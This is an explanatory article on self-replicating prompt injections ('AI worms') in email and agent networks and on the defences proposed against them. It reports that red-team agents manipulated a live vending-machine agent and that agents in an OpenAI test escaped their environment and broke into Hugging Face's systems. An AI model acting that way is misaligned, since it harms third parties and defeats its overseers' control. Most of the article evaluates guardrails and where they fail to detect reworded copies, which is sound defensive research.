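All of this happened in simulations, but an earlier OpenAI test suggests that attacks developed in a simulation can work on a live agent. GPT-Red practised on a simulated version of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. Its attacks did not copy themselves, but they got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

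### Worms that break into computers

The term "AI worm" also covers a different kind of attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to break into computers. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of methods and fail when none of them works. This one examines each machine, plans an attack and revises the plan if the first attempt fails. The researchers ran it with a locally hosted model inside a closed virtual network.

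The adaptive worm uses its own model to attack ordinary computers, which need not run any AI. A self-replicating prompt can spread only through AI systems that read it and follow its instructions. The adaptive worm is therefore evidence about how well models can hack, but it doesn't bear on whether malicious text can spread through agent networks.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days before defenders contained them. The incident caused real trouble outside a laboratory, but the agents were carrying out an attack themselves and had not passed a malicious prompt to one another.

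### Reports of real outbreaks

As of the end of September 2026, no self-replicating prompt was known to have spread among real users' agents, according to IT之家's *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026), a Chinese technology news article. OpenAI also reported no sign of the injections it had newly found in real security incidents or anywhere else outside its training and testing environments. But a small outbreak could go unnoticed because the infected messages would come from genuine accounts and contain mostly normal text.

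Little evidence supports the suggestion that AI models may have secretly planted self-replicating prompts across the internet. It appeared in an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, headlined *OpenAI自曝：AI模型或已在全网秘密植入自我复制提示词，训练已被迫叫停*. The article relies on a television appearance by the American politician Andrew Yang, who was passing on the view of an unnamed laboratory head. It presents OpenAI's post as confirmation, but the post describes only simulated agents.

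## Defences against self-replicating prompts

A defence can stop an outbreak without stopping every copy of the worm if it brings the reproduction number (R) below 1. If each infected user would infect R others without defences, the defences have to block more than 1 − 1/R of those infections. That threshold is 37.5% for an R of 1.6 and 95% for an R of 20, the value in the conference version of the Morris II paper.

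### The Virtual Donkey

Cohen and colleagues built a guardrail, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for text copied from a model's input into its output. The Morris II prompt has to come out of the model unchanged, so an infected draft, unlike most ordinary drafts, shares long stretches of text with one of the emails the model was given.

After the model writes a draft, the guardrail compares it with each email in the model's context, using three measures of overlap. BLEU counts short runs of words that appear in both texts. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, even with gaps. METEOR matches single words, including near matches such as different forms of one word. For each measure, the guardrail keeps only the highest score across the emails, since one infected email is enough to spread the worm. A small classifier then turns the three scores into a probability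 that the draft contains a worm. If the probability is above a set threshold, the assistant warns the user, who decides whether to send the draft.

DonkeyRail, the guardrail in the conference version, needs no second language model, so it is fast and uses little compute. Cohen and colleagues report a delay of 7.6 to 38.3 milliseconds. They considered having another model judge every draft, but that would add a model call each time. They also rejected a length limit, which would flag long but harmless emails, and a filter for known overrides, which could miss new ones.

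To train and test the Virtual Donkey guardrail, the researchers had an assistant answer 50 emails for each of 100 Enron employees, with ten retrieved emails in the context. They then repeated this with the infected email replacing one of the ten. This gave 5,000 clean and 5,000 infected drafts, split 70/30 between training and testing. In testing, the guardrail caught every infected draft (a true-positive rate of 1.0) and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean ones (a false-positive rate of 0.015).

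That was an easy test, because every infected draft came from the same prompt, which the classifier had already seen in training. The researchers also picked the threshold that caught every worm, apparently using the test drafts. They then tried three new payloads, 20 unfamiliar overrides, and a different mail collection made up of 1,500 of Hillary Clinton's emails from her time as Secretary of State.

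| Test | Worms caught at default threshold | False alarms at default threshold | False alarms if every worm is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, Enron mail | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New payload: odd writing style | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New payload: phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New payload: advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Unfamiliar overrides | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
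| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The paper calls the guardrail robust to unfamiliar worms. At the default threshold, that seems fair for new payloads and overrides, but much less so for the Clinton emails, where the guardrail missed one worm in 16 and flagged one clean draft in eight. A threshold that caught every worm would make it unusable in four of the five new tests. Some of the drafts that were hardest to catch may not have contained worms, though, because the researchers labelled a draft as infected whenever the infected email was in the context, even if the model had failed to copy the prompt.

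If worms are rare, a false-positive rate of 1.5% means that most of the guardrail's warnings are false. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in 10,000 is infected. In 10,000 drafts, the guardrail catches the infected one and flags about 150 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are real. A user who writes 20 drafts a day would get a false warning roughly every three days and would probably learn to dismiss them. If an outbreak infected one draft in 100, there would be only about 1.5 false warnings for each true one, but by then the worm would already be common.

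### Copies that change their wording

A more basic objection is that a prompt need not copy itself word for word, since the next assistant may still follow a reworded version. Cohen and colleagues come closest to answering this in their limitations section, where they concede that they did not test the guardrail against attackers who adapt to it. They say that it makes an attack more laborious but does not prevent one. They defend it on the grounds that nothing else was stopping such worms, so even a partial obstacle would considerably reduce the risk from Morris II.

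*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested the DonkeyRail guardrail on a chain of three email agents. The planted text asked each agent to do a small sum, in place of a harmful payload, and to pass the procedure on. A copy counted as working, whatever its wording, if the next two agents both did the sum with new numbers. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 attempts produced a working copy, and DonkeyRail missed eight of those. If users deleted every flagged draft, that miss rate would reduce a reproduction number of 20 only to about 8.

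The guardrail also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. In 68 of those cases, the user had asked the agent to quote an email or reuse a template. Such requests made up half of the legitimate tasks, so the false-alarm rate would be lower in ordinary mail. The 48 simple acknowledgements caused no false alarms. Raising the threshold cut false alarms from 70 to 15, but the guardrail then caught only one of the 19 working copies.

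GPT-6.1 Sol never passed the procedure on, so the guardrail had no spread to prevent, yet it flagged 98 of the model's 192 legitimate replies. Blocking those replies would have cut the number of correctly completed tasks from 188 to 93. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), the dominant finding in research on attacks against machine learning is that proposed detectors fail once attackers adapt to them.

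Xiao identifies another problem that no better measure of similarity could solve. A draft that repeats a client's phone number may be fine if the recipient is allowed to have it, but is a leak if not. A guardrail that checks only the text can't distinguish the two cases. It also needs information about who is allowed to see what.

### Limiting what the assistant retrieves

The simplest restriction is on which emails enter the store. Cohen and colleagues suggest keeping only emails from known senders, or only those the user wrote or answered. This would keep out a stranger's first infected email, but later copies come from the user's colleagues, who are known senders. Storing fewer emails would also leave the assistant with less material for its drafts.

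In *Position* (2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft propose a stricter rule, participant-aware access control, mainly to prevent data theft. An assistant may use a document only if everyone involved in the interaction has permission to read it. When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, the assistant can draw only on documents that both may see. An instruction hidden in Bob's email may still influence the model, but it can't make the model reveal documents that Bob isn't allowed to read, because none are in the context.

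The rule could stop Morris II from spreading too, although Bhatt and colleagues do not test this. If the assistant treats each email as readable only by its sender and recipients, it cannot retrieve the attacker's infected email to Alice when Alice writes to Carol, because Carol never had access to it. Retrieved text can then reach only people who could already read it. The protection is weaker for documents that a whole company can read, since the assistant could retrieve an infected one for anyone's draft.

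Bhatt and colleagues favour this rule because it does not depend on a model or filter recognising an attack. However, it makes the assistant much less useful. When Alice writes to Carol, she often needs information from her correspondence with other people, which the assistant would have to ignore unless Carol also had access to it. Microsoft already applies the principle in Copilot Tuning, which trains models on a company's own data and lets users access a model only if they may read all the documents used to train it. This use differs from retrieving emails, and it does not measure how well the rule would contain a worm.

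### Separating instructions from untrusted text

Another approach lets the assistant read the infected email but prevents the email's text from determining what the assistant does next. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, divides the work between two models. As Xiao describes it, one model turns the user's request into a program. The other, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and fills in predefined fields. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may read it, and checks tool use against a policy.

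Suppose a user asks the assistant to tell a colleague when Friday's meeting starts. The program finds the relevant email, extracts a time and puts it in a message. An infected email might supply the wrong time, but it could not add a recipient or a second message, and a field that accepts only a time cannot hold a self-replicating prompt. If the message includes free text from the email, such as a summary, that text could contain the prompt, and stopping the worm would depend on the policy about who may receive the text.

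Such a system is least useful when the user wants the assistant to act on an email, such as by doing what a manager asked for in her last message, because the right steps then depend on text that the planning model is not supposed to see. Someone also has to write policies strict enough to help without blocking normal work.

Cross similarly recommends checking that one agent's output fits a fixed structure before another agent reads it. This suits agents that exchange orders or dates better than those that exchange long reports.

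### Limits on tools, and human approval

A worm cannot spread from an infected agent that cannot send anything. Zha and Wang tested this on one of the three agent platforms they had attacked. When they disabled messaging, the worm stayed in the infected agent's files but did not spread. When they disabled file writing instead, it spread but did not persist. Only the most restricted setting prevented both spread and persistence, but it also stopped the agent from doing its ordinary work. Disabling messaging is enough to end an outbreak, but it is impractical for agents that people use to send email.

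As a compromise, an agent can keep its tools but ask for human approval before using some of them. Cross suggests requiring approval for bulk messages and for overwriting shared code or files. Requiring it for bulk messages would do little against Morris II, which spreads through single emails that the user wanted to send anyway. Requiring it for every message would cover that case, but would also cause the kind of interruptions that led one OpenClaw user to abandon approvals.

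Human approval stops an attack only if the reviewer notices it. Bhatt and colleagues argue that an attacker can extract data even when people review both the incoming email and the assistant's reply, because the reply can contain the data in disguised form.

### Stopping files from reinfecting an agent

Zha and Wang designed a defence, RTW-A, against worms that persist in an agent's files. It is based on the order of events in an attack. Untrusted text enters a file, the model later reads the file, and the agent then does something risky, such as sending a message or running a command. Each step is normal by itself, so a permission system that judges one action at a time cannot detect the pattern.

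RTW-A runs in the software around the model. It labels files that contain untrusted text and anything the model writes after reading such text. It does not load a labelled file while the agent can still take risky actions. Agents cannot edit the files that define their identity and rules. Notes enter long-term memory only if they fit a fixed format, which has no place for future instructions or commands. An agent that has read an outside email or web page can still summarise and analyse, but the software blocks risky actions or requires approval for them.

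Zha and Wang report that this defence blocked every attack they had demonstrated on one platform and that the agent could still do its legitimate work. They do not give the number of trials or the delay the defence adds. They also prove that no worm can complete the sequence if the software catches every relevant read and action, the labels never get lost, and the model cannot remove them. The proof would not cover a real system where an agent could open a file by a route the software does not monitor.

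Taken literally, the rules would heavily restrict an email agent, because almost every task starts with reading an outside message. After reading one, the agent could not reply by itself until the software had reset its context or an outside check had cleared the text. RTW-A would also treat Morris II's infected email as untrusted. But if it only asked for approval before sending, it would add little protection, because users in the Morris II study already decide whether to send each draft.

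### Labels on messages between agents

Lee and Tiwari propose a much lighter measure called LLM Tagging. The application adds a marker to every agent's response so the next agent can tell it apart from a user's request. In their experiments, neither tagging nor the existing defences they tried were enough alone, but tagging combined with those defences gave strong protection.

Adding a marker takes almost no effort, but it only helps if the model takes it into account. The model also has to decide which messages from other agents to follow. Ignoring all of them would protect an agent from infection, but it would then be unable to do delegated work.

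### Training models to resist

Training a model to resist injections protects every application that runs on it, without changing how people use an assistant. OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training each main model since GPT-5.3. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

A model can also seem safer simply because it refuses more requests. OpenAI checked for this with general capability tests and tasks designed to expose needless refusals, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected. On that evidence, training burdens users less than any of the other defences, although OpenAI was testing its own model.

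According to Cross, OpenAI is responding to GPT-Red's discovery of self-replicating injections by making self-reproduction an explicit goal for GPT-Red, so that training teaches future models to resist both obeying an injection and copying it. No one has yet published a measure of how much this helps. Cross cites outside commentators who doubt that training alone will be enough, and GPT-6 Sol's remaining failures on indirect injections give their doubts some support.

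Combining defences would help, because their effects multiply if they fail independently. One defence that blocks 80% of infections would then cut a reproduction number of 20 to 4, and a second equally good one would cut it to 0.8. But defences may well fail together, because a prompt whose wording gets past the model's training might also get past a guardrail that looks for familiar wording.

### Protecting the whole network

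Most of these measures protect one assistant or one company's agents. Hammond and colleagues also recommend protecting the whole network with secure protocols for communication between agents, monitoring, and tests that involve many agents at once. These are proposals for further work and have no measured results against worms.

Several of the defences above would need a shared protocol to work between companies. Labels for untrusted text, or for messages written by an agent, are of little use if they disappear when an email leaves the company. Agents with different owners would need a common way to attach these labels and to check that nobody had removed or forged them. Competing companies would have to agree on the protocol, and an assistant that ignored it could still pass a worm on.

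An email provider could monitor for outbreaks with a guardrail that is too unreliable for individual users. If its customers wrote a million drafts a day, the Virtual Donkey's false-positive rate of 1.5% would produce about 15,000 false warnings daily. A hundred infected drafts would barely change the total number of warnings, but 10,000 would raise it to about 25,000. The provider could then pause automatic sending or search for text that the flagged drafts had in common. This monitoring would require analysing warnings from private mail, and it would cover only the provider's own customers.

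Tests with many agents could measure a worm's reproduction number directly, which tests of a single model cannot do. Xiao's chain of three agents is a small step toward this, but it put each output directly into the next agent's context. A fuller test would let the system handle retrieval and delivery, and would mix agents from different developers, since Zha and Wang's worm spread between platforms without changes.
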